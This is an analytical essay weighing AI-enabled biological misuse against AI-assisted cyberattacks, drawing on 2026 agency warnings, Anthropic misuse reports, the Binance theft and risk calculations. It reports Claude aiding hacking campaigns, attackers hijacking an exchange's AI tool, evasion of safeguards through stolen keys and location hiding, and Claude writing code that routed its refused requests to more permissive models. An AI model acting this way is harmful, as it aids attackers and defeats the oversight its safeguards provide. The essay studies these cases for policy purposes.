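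Two other cases involved attackers with few resources. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 European organisations, including political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a website where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

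In the other case, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. The team had Claude search for software flaws around the clock, and one automated search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company.

### The autumn of 2026

Government agencies began to report a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks in November. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

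Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because the attackers were using old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections between programs, rather than newly discovered flaws. They found these weaknesses with attack software that gives an AI agent a goal, lets it work through the steps and can run against many organisations at once.

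The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the easy availability of this software, along with cheap, capable open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be quieter. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026). Security companies were also tracking a rise (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

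Much of the concern was about ARTEX, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers began using it within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer hosted it after 8 October, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cited a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent of them first appeared after the program left GitHub. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

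On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI said that attackers had run AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. It did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. Earlier that week CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" such incidents in the United States, but it did not separate attempts from break-ins.

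The warnings came soon after technology failures at several US agencies. Officials attributed most of these failures to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

One of the few counts of actual breaches comes from Japan. Nippon.com (2026) reported in *Double Trouble* that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The figure covers all such breaches, whatever tools the attackers used, though people think many of them involved AI. The number of separate attacks may also have grown less than the number of reports, since one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to report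 a breach.

The largest loss of the autumn was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Binance's own investigators found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), thought the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

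The Binance theft is therefore weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, but better evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems. The FBI advised in December that an internal AI tool that reads outside material should not be able to make payments without a person's approval.

The loss was more than six times the billion-dollar figure in California's SB 53, but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that counted as a catastrophe under Anthropic's 2023 policy.

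### How much harm AI added

Counts of targets make AI-assisted attacks look more successful than they were. The table compares targets with results in four campaigns. Anthropic reported the first three, and the security company CrowdStrike reported the fourth, an October campaign by a China-based group using ARTEX.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Email records stolen from at least 8 |
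| Team with two undergraduates | About 50 | Data or access obtained at 3 |
| Lone activist | 42 | Inside access at 14 or more |
| Group tracked by CrowdStrike | More than 200 | Malicious software planted at 9 |

The success rates in the four results are not comparable because they measure different things. A low success rate can also be enough for attackers. If an AI agent can target 200 organisations with little more effort than ten, nine successes may make the attempt worthwhile. The 200 included foreign ministries on several continents.

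Counts of AI-assisted crimes also include crimes that would have happened without AI. Suppose a gang would have robbed 10 companies in a year with its old tools, and robs 25 with AI. The count is 25, but AI added only 15. If the gang instead uses AI to rob the same 10 companies in less time, the count is 10 and AI added none. The number of AI-assisted attacks will therefore rise as criminals adopt AI, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

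Anthropic tried to judge how AI had changed each attacker's speed, scale and depth, but could not observe the same attackers working without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Russian spies stole government email long before chatbots existed. AI probably explains more of what the activist did, since one person could hardly have attacked 42 organisations and built a search engine for the stolen data in a few months without help.

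The sources agree more closely on what AI changed. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. CISA and the NCSC both said attackers were using familiar methods faster and against more organisations. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expected AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. The best-supported conclusion is that AI increased the number of attacks a given group could carry out. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much extra loss this caused.

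More automated attacks are not always more harmful. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. An AI agent that works alone saves the attacker time, but the damage depends mainly on who the victim is and what the attacker takes.

### Five cases in biology

The people in the five biology cases were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, countries and institutions, and wrote that it did not claim they had intended harm. All of them were in places where the company does not offer its models, and they reached Claude by hiding their locations. Several used resellers that passed on requests from many customers at once.

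| Research | What Anthropic's safeguards blocked | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread by mosquitoes more harmful | A request for help with a grant application | Later, editing papers on the research |
| How a bird flu virus adapts to mammals | The work on its stronger models | Planning, data analysis and writing, on weaker models |
| How a family of viruses that includes smallpox escapes the immune system | Nothing | Drafting a complete grant application |
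| A collection of venom molecules and software to improve them | Very little | Building both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Very little | The redesign and progress reports |

Anthropic had the strongest grounds for concern in the first case. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave access to Claude to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian or military institutions.

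Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the change as a way to reduce needless refusals. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers about it. The papers described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the original proposal had been to enhance the virus.

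In the second case, the safeguards limited the help the researcher got but did not stop it. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the models had given mainly clerical help and that the project was at a very early stage. It also thought that the research group probably had samples of the virus, which would mean the project was not purely theoretical.

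Anthropic's safeguards allowed the other three projects largely by design, because the company built its biological classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. The third project, on the smallpox family, involved weakening a virus, and the last two mainly aimed at new medicines. Claude Opus 5 wrote the third project's entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. A novice could not have carried out the project, but the time saved could be valuable to a scientist with a high-containment laboratory.

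The 2023 policies focused mainly on misuse by novices. Anthropic found trained people, some of them state-funded, using AI to speed up work they could already do.

### Misuse or ordinary research?

Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The objection is fairer for the biology cases than for the cyber ones. Anthropic published technical traces of several of the hacking groups, but it left out almost everything an outsider could look up about the biology cases.

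Anthropic had a good reason for this secrecy, since it would be unfair to name scientists it was not accusing of anything. In the first case, it also told the authorities and other affected AI companies what it had found. But having a good reason for secrecy does not make its account more reliable. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for giving its strongest biological tools only to vetted users, so it has an interest in how they look. But it also admitted that a banned operator had returned within days and that Claude had written code to get round its own refusals. These details are unflattering, so Anthropic probably did not invent them.

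A second objection is that the research may have been as legitimate as it seemed. Scientists study how viruses adapt in order to spot dangerous natural strains early, and they study toxins to develop painkillers. These researchers hid their locations, but that is little evidence that they meant harm. Suppose 1,000 biologists in a blocked country use Claude and one of them wants to make a weapon. All 1,000 have to hide their locations, so the chance that any one biologist who does so is the dangerous one is still 1 in 1,000.

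Anthropic's wider search also suggests that most such work is harmless. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse.

Anthropic replied that intent is unusually easy to hide in biology. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a careful weapons programme would ask only questions that sound medical. Its scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported the same difficulty in judging intent.

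The history is good evidence that a sincere scientist can be working on a harmful project. But if honest researchers and those in a hidden weapons programme would ask the same medical-sounding questions, the questions cannot count as evidence of a weapons programme. Other evidence is needed, such as who pays for the research, where it takes place and whether the description changes when someone objects. The first case has some evidence of this kind in the military institute and the reworded papers. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. This is suspicious, but scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished results.

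Anthropic concluded from its findings that state-linked researchers were getting round its controls to do work with possible military uses. It did not think the findings showed that Claude was about to help anyone carry out a biological attack. David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, wrote in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. He found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the activity. That is too generous to the safeguards in the first case, where both the platform and the research continued.

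Many specialists are more worried than this record alone would justify. Bettelheim and Owens cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure does not separate the experts who think the risk has already risen from those who expect it to rise.

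### Why the two records are hard to compare

The counts of 832 cyber accounts and five biology cases don't show how much more common cyber misuse is, because they were selected differently. The five are examples that Anthropic chose to publish, while the 832 are accounts with enough detail to analyse. The standard for inclusion also differs. Many of the cyber cases involve a confirmed break-in, whereas a biology case may involve only a request for help with a grant application, and none of the five involves confirmed harm to a victim.

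Companies also detect the two kinds of misuse at different rates. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users planning cyberattacks and 10 planning biological misuse. If the company catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, it will report 500 cyber cases and one biological case. Cyber misuse would look 500 times as common when it was 100 times as common. Nobody knows the detection rates, but a request to break into a named company is much easier to recognise than a weapons project disguised as vaccine research.

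The reports could also overstate how common biological misuse is relative to cyberattack, because a company that looks harder for one kind of misuse will find more of it. Anthropic has used classifiers to detect dangerous biology since May 2025, and its 30-day search concentrated on institutions it already distrusted.

Each developer sees only what happens on its own service, and sometimes not all of that. The platform in the first biology case used a service that kept no record of its users' requests, and sent the most sensitive ones to other companies. Some of the hackers ran Claude with access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appeared under those customers' names. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks.

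Open-weight models widen the gap because developers have no record of how they are used. For cyberattacks, others can partly fill it, since victims notice missing data, security companies investigate, and regulators such as Japan's count the reports. The NCSC could see that attackers were using open-weight models even though no developer was monitoring that use. If a scientist planned a biological weapon with such a model, there would be no victim to report it until someone released the weapon, so biological misuse of these models is much harder to detect than cyber misuse.

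Governments could collect some of the missing evidence themselves, but few are ready to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Such reports would add to the already large record on cyberattack, but in biology near misses may be the only record that anyone can collect before an attack.

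## Whether biology deserved priority on the information of 2023

The record of misuse cannot show which danger deserved more attention, so any ranking has to rest on how bad an attack could be, how much likelier AI makes it, and how long defences take to build. People could reason about all three in 2023, although they had few numbers.

### The case for biology

In September 2025 Anthropic gave two main reasons for its early focus on biological risk, which it called "low-probability/high-impact". A virus could spread far beyond an attacker's first victims. The physical obstacles were also shrinking, because synthetic DNA was getting cheaper, reagents came in standard kits and basic laboratory machines were easy to buy. Anthropic wrote this two years after its first policy, but both reasons already applied in 2023.

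The argument for giving biology priority begins with the worst case, in which an attacker starts one outbreak of a contagious virus and it spreads to later victims without the attacker having to reach them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. Its central estimate was that an epidemic from such an attack would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

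Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, also spread without further effort, but their estimated harm is much smaller than that of biological misuse. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that NotPetya, a worm that Russia used against Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, and that a worse version could have done about $100 billion. Righetti treated 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. On that scale, 2.5 million deaths come to roughly $20 trillion, about 200 times the estimated damage from the worse version of NotPetya.

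However, severity justifies special attention to a few contagious pathogens more than to biological weapons in general. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and Righetti estimated that even an attack with a contagious virus had only about a 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic.

Biological harm is also harder to undo. A company can restore wiped computers from backups, but deaths are permanent. WannaCry, another worm of 2017, contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and a biological virus has no equivalent. Some cyber harm is permanent too, since stolen medical records can't be made private again and an attack that shuts down a hospital can kill patients. But permanence matters to policy mainly because it takes away the chance to learn from mistakes. A government can tighten its rules after a year of heavy cyber losses, but it may not discover that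 its biological precautions are too weak until a pandemic occurs.

The case for starting this work in 2023 also depends on how long defences take to build. US health officials first issued guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and it was still voluntary in 2026. If a defence takes five years to build and a dangerous model arrives in three, a government that starts immediately will still finish two years late.

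A new virus may have no vaccine, whereas a hospital that is slow to fix a software flaw can usually install a patch that already exists. Software defenders can be slow as well, and patching a flaw in health care takes an average of 491 days. Drug companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, but more than a million people died of the disease in that year.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) gives a newer version of the argument about timing, in which AI became dangerous in cyber first and biology will follow. Scores on SecureBio's index of biological tests have risen with successive generations of models. The organisation also believes that biological threats favour attackers over defenders. It expects governments to have more trouble recognising when a model becomes dangerous in biology than in cyber. Because people who get biological help from a model must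 still do the laboratory work, the danger will probably grow gradually, without a clear threshold.

A reader commenting on the article asked how a higher score would show that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. The Active Site trial makes this hard to answer, because models that did well on written tests did not noticeably raise the number of novices who finished the laboratory work. Rising scores are good evidence that AI models' biological knowledge is following the same path as their hacking skill, but they are much weaker evidence that attacks will follow too, and they don't indicate when attacks might happen.

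The last step is that such a large danger deserves priority even if it is unlikely. Without some limit, this reasoning would let anyone win an argument by imagining a big enough disaster. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, determining with confidence whether AI increases the danger requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. In 2023 people had an outline of such an account but no robust way to test it. The step therefore holds only if the probability is above some minimum, which a simple calculation can roughly estimate.

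### The case for cyberattack

The case for giving cyberattack priority starts with the many attackers already at work. Halstead and Righetti estimated from a small survey that there were about a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, and 100 to 1,000 well-known criminal groups and similar organisations. Attackers also use new abilities quickly. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

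Biology has no comparable episode. Righetti assumed that about 3 in every 10 million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try in a given year to make a virus for such an attack.

Most hackers, however, want money or data, and many would steal it without AI, so a policy about catastrophes could reasonably leave ordinary crime to the police. But enough additional thefts would together cost as much as another NotPetya.

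Cyberattacks need no laboratory, which is an advantage for theft and for worms. The advantage is smaller for attacks on power grids or water systems, which require a much broader set of skills than finding and exploiting a flaw. Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms partly because the main thing that stops less skilled attackers from releasing them is being unable to write what they call elite exploits. An elite exploit works on more than ten million systems, gives the attacker a high degree of control and does not need the victim to click on anything.

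Progress in programming was another reason to expect AI cyberattacks. AI companies were working hard to improve their models' programming because customers wanted it, and a model that gets better at programming tends to get better at hacking. SecureBio points out that cybersecurity experts had warned for years that models were passing the milestones that would make them useful in real attacks.

But specialists did not foresee how fast this would happen. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and successful forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nobody has shown that it meets this exact standard, but Halstead and Righetti now think both forecasts look conservative.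 If specialists were probably off by years just months before the announcement, policymakers in 2023 can hardly be blamed for failing to predict the date. They could still have anticipated the trend, and Shevlane and colleagues had put cyber-offence first in their table of dangerous capabilities in May 2023.

Cyberattacks could also cause rare disasters. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that a group might lose control of its AI agents, which could then attack poorly protected infrastructure such as water or food supplies. In the same article, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, instead expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics."

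The record so far supports Easterly. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with the security researcher Joshua Saxe, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never happened. Its absence is weak evidence for giving biology priority, because the biological catastrophe has not happened either. Comparing the two rare disasters therefore depends on estimates of their probability and size.

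### A break-even calculation

The comparison needs three quantities. Let L be the cyber losses that AI adds each year, D the cost of a pandemic, and Δp the amount that AI adds to the yearly probability of one. Biology then carries more expected harm if

Δp × D > L, or Δp > L ÷ D.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds $50 billion a year in cyber losses, a tenth of Anthropic's estimate of what cybercrime already costs, and that a pandemic costs $10 trillion. Biological misuse would then carry more expected harm if AI raised the annual probability of a pandemic by more than 0.5 percentage points ($50 billion divided by $10 trillion), or one additional pandemic every 200 years.

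The answer varies greatly with the inputs. Each cell in the table shows how many percentage points AI would have to add each year.

| Cyber losses AI adds each year | Pandemic costs $1 trillion | Pandemic costs $10 trillion | Pandemic costs $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $50 billion | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $250 billion | 25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Published estimates fall above and below these break-even figures. Righetti estimated that capable AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, an increase of 0.85 points. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model, and their middle estimates put the rise at 0.5 points, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which equals the break-even figure for a $10 trillion pandemic.

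In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median forecast of 46 experts rose further, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but it covered only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. At $8 million a life, 100,000 deaths come to $0.8 trillion, so the probability of an epidemic that size would have to rise by more than 6 percentage points to outweigh $50 billion in cyber losses. Larger epidemics would require a smaller rise, so the result depends heavily on how many of the epidemics the experts had in mind were close to the minimum size.

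All these increases also depend on AI reaching a certain level first. Righetti's figure applies only if AI enables a further 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The Active Site trial found no such jump. Someone in 2023 might have given AI a one in three chance of reaching that level while the policies were in force, which would cut the expected increase from 0.85 points to about 0.28, below the break-even figure of 0.5. But the cyber losses were uncertain too. If they had an even chance of reaching $50 billion and would otherwise be zero, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the break-even figure would be 0.25 points, which puts biology narrowly ahead again.

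Better laboratory skills may also add less danger than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) reports forecasters' estimates of the risk if a future trial like Active Site's found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, which would add 0.3 percentage points if the chance started at 0.3 percent.

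The two GovAI models come closest to a comparison on equal terms, because both estimate the harm once AI has passed a dangerous level and nobody has added further safeguards. Righetti put the added biological harm at about $100 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti put the added harm from worms at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so biology leads by a factor of 10 to 100. That lead is uncertain because worms are only one kind of cyberattack, and survey respondents asked directly about total worm damage gave higher figures, in the tens of billions of dollars a year. The biological model also leaves out attacks by states. Righetti worked on both models, so they are not independent.

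The uncertainty favours biology because it raises expected harm. Righetti's 90 percent range for the raised probability runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. If the true value were equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, the middle value would be 1 percent, but the average would be 3.7 percent, and expected harm depends on the average. A sceptic can fairly object that the top of such a range has the least evidence behind it and should not decide the result.

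Policy should focus on the risk where it can prevent the most harm, which may not be the risk with the greater expected harm. If a policy could prevent 10 percent of the added biological harm and 40 percent of the added cyber harm, the break-even figure would rise fourfold, from 0.5 to 2 points. If the percentages were reversed, it would fall to about 0.13 points.

Evidence on these percentages is thin. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondent expected two measures to reduce the risk from worms: keeping a model closed, with safeguards, and giving defenders early access to it. Respondents disagreed widely about how much these measures would help. Several doubted that four months of early access would be enough, and respondents noted that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers.

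### What terrorists have managed so far

The calculation depends on how often someone will try to start an epidemic and succeed. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviewed terrorists' record with weapons of mass destruction for CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at West Point. That record is one of failure, by groups with far more money and people than a lone attacker.

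Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 13 people. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet its chemical weapons stayed crude. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI held Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, solely responsible. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

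In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity. Bergen's cases suggest that the first two have been very low. Attackers usually choose guns and vehicles, which are easier to get and more reliable, and those who tried something more exotic mostly failed. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure about severity because the physical barriers remain, but they say the overall effect could be significantly higher than they expect, particularly for biology.

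The history is weaker evidence about contagious viruses than about unusual weapons in general. Most of Bergen's cases involve chemicals or toxins, which cannot start an epidemic, and none of the attackers had a capable AI model. Bergen accepts these limits and thinks the barriers may now fall. Terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 people behind five major attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or a technical subject. Bergen also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

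Bergen finds the new danger more believable because AI executives, not politicians, are warning of it. That is a weak reason, since executives have their own interests and much of what they cite is scores on written tests. The evidence that terrorists are adopting AI is better. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. These findings fit the expectation in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

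Experts' past forecasts of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks were often too vague to be useful. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of such an attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so the forecast arguably came true. But according to the head of the CIA's operations against the bombers, the blasts killed the victims, not the gas. Because attacks like these could count as fulfilling it, the forecast is little help in estimating the chance of a pandemic.

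Overestimating a danger can also be disastrous. Fear that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into war. That war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. Testing a chatbot before release is a very small burden by comparison, so a much lower probability of danger is enough to justify it. Bergen's history is therefore a better argument against drastic measures than against the tests and safeguards that companies adopted.

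### What three quiet years can show

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with AI since the first policies appeared. Both people who thought the danger small and people who think the precautions worked can cite this in their favour. The table compares three possible explanations. The first probability is Righetti's estimate without dangerous AI, the second is Righetti's estimate with it, and the third is invented.

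| Explanation | Yearly probability of an epidemic | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds no danger | 0.15% | 99.6% |
| AI adds danger and precautions do nothing | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| AI adds danger and precautions prevent most of it | 0.3% | 99.1% |

The quiet period therefore barely helps to choose between them. Someone who began by thinking the first two explanations equally likely would now give the first a 50.6 percent chance, and would need about 81 years without an epidemic to consider it twice as likely as the second.

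Other evidence counts against giving safeguards most of the credit for the absence of biological attacks. Anthropic activated its stronger protections only in May 2025, and long before that anyone could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model such as Llama 2, so a determined attacker did not have to defeat Claude's classifiers. The limits of the early models, the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to cause a pandemic probably explain more of the absence. Attacks could still occur as models improve, even if the number of such people stays the same.

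Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation* of the Lucretius problem, their name for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Anyone who treats three years without an attack as proof of safety makes this mistake. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating an attack as proof that the danger was real and the absence of one as proof that precautions worked, in which case no event could count against the policy.

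The solution is to decide beforehand which evidence would lower the estimate, and to look for it where results arrive sooner than pandemics do, such as in laboratory trials. After seeing the results of the Active Site trial, most forecasters consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A small change was reasonable because the trial had not ruled out a moderate effect.

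Hindsight can mislead people about cyberattack in the same way. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 shows that the danger was real, but not that it deserved priority in 2023. That depends on whether the added losses were larger than the expected harm from biology, and nobody has measured either.

### Why experts have not settled the ranking

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts gave "weapons & cyberattacks" a 21 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and a 12 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. More experts put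 this risk among their top three concerns than any other.

The category covers malicious software as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and autonomous weapons, so its score cannot be used to rank biological misuse against cyberattack. An expert who feared only pandemics and another who feared only cyberattacks could have given the same answer, and the answers do not show which danger the measures would reduce more. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", scored 21.5 percent and also includes both cyber-offence and weapons development. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

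The definition of a catastrophe makes the answers even harder to interpret. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The worst worm that Halstead and Righetti considered would cost close to $100 billion, while a million deaths, valued at $8 million each, would equal $8 trillion, 80 times as much. Saeri and colleagues note that the different measures of harm at each level may not be equivalent. Spread evenly over five years, a 21 percent chance is about 4.6 percent a year, several times Righetti's highest central estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The experts may have been more pessimistic than Righetti, or they may have been thinking mostly of other kinds of events.

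In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how it will happen.

Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the team thought the first major event would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since those are the risks that companies and government institutes mainly test for. The attackers would probably use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The threshold for a major event is close to the one in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

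Casper's forecast does not favour either biology or cyberattack, and even if the event it describes happened, that might not show which deserved priority. A toxin that seriously injured 60 people would count as such an event, although a toxin could never cause a pandemic. A politically motivated cyberattack that cost $2 billion would also count. The theft from Binance cost three times as much, but it was not obviously terrorism.

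Which kind of attack came first would also mostly reflect how often each kind happens. If qualifying cyberattacks were ten times as common as qualifying biological attacks, a cyberattack would come first about 91 percent of the time. Biological attacks could still cause more expected harm if the average one did more than ten times as much damage as the average cyberattack.

### What the writers of 2023 could justify

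People had tried to estimate the risk of biological catastrophe before the first policies appeared. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters. The institute and Williams later explained that it had moved some questions about engineered pathogens into a separate survey because it worried about spreading dangerous information. These forecasts were about pathogens, so they did not isolate how much risk AI might add. In 2023 nobody could have shown whether AI would add 0.5 percentage points a year to the risk.

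Putting biology first was therefore a defensible bet for work that takes a long time. The possible harm was far larger than from cyberattacks, governments might get no useful warning, and nobody yet had a good way to test whether a chatbot helped in a laboratory. Starting with biology made sense for a company that, like Anthropic, had to build its tests one at a time.

The same information gave no good reason to leave cyberattack out. Attackers were already active, models were visibly improving at programming, and the break-even figures were close enough that a reasonable person could have ranked cyberattack first. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was consistent with this, since it applied the ASL-3 threshold to both dangers while testing biology first. The case for biology did not justify the company's decision in October 2024 to move cyber operations out of its firm thresholds.

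## Whether the 2023 measures suited each risk

Biological misuse may have deserved priority in 2023 but received the wrong safeguards. Most measures that companies adopted limit what an AI model will do for its users. These limits work best when few honest people need the withheld help and attackers cannot easily find it elsewhere. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for step-by-step help with a biological weapon, but security staff look for software flaws every day.

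### Filters, vetting and DNA orders

A company can design a biological filter narrowly, as Anthropic did when it aimed its classifiers at the long exchanges a weapon-maker would need. These filters have also become harder to get past. Richard Moulange, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin in January 2026 that the British government's best testers needed hours to get around the safeguards of leading closed models, up from minutes. A few hours' work will deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

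Filters screen requests, so they work poorly when a dangerous project looks like ordinary research, as it might have in several of the biology cases that Anthropic reported in 2026. Another approach is to vet users. Moulange wants AI companies to give biodefence researchers early access to new models, sometimes without safeguards, and suggests using existing security clearances to choose them. Vetting is weak against insiders such as Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. He worked at a leading US biodefence laboratory and would presumably have passed.

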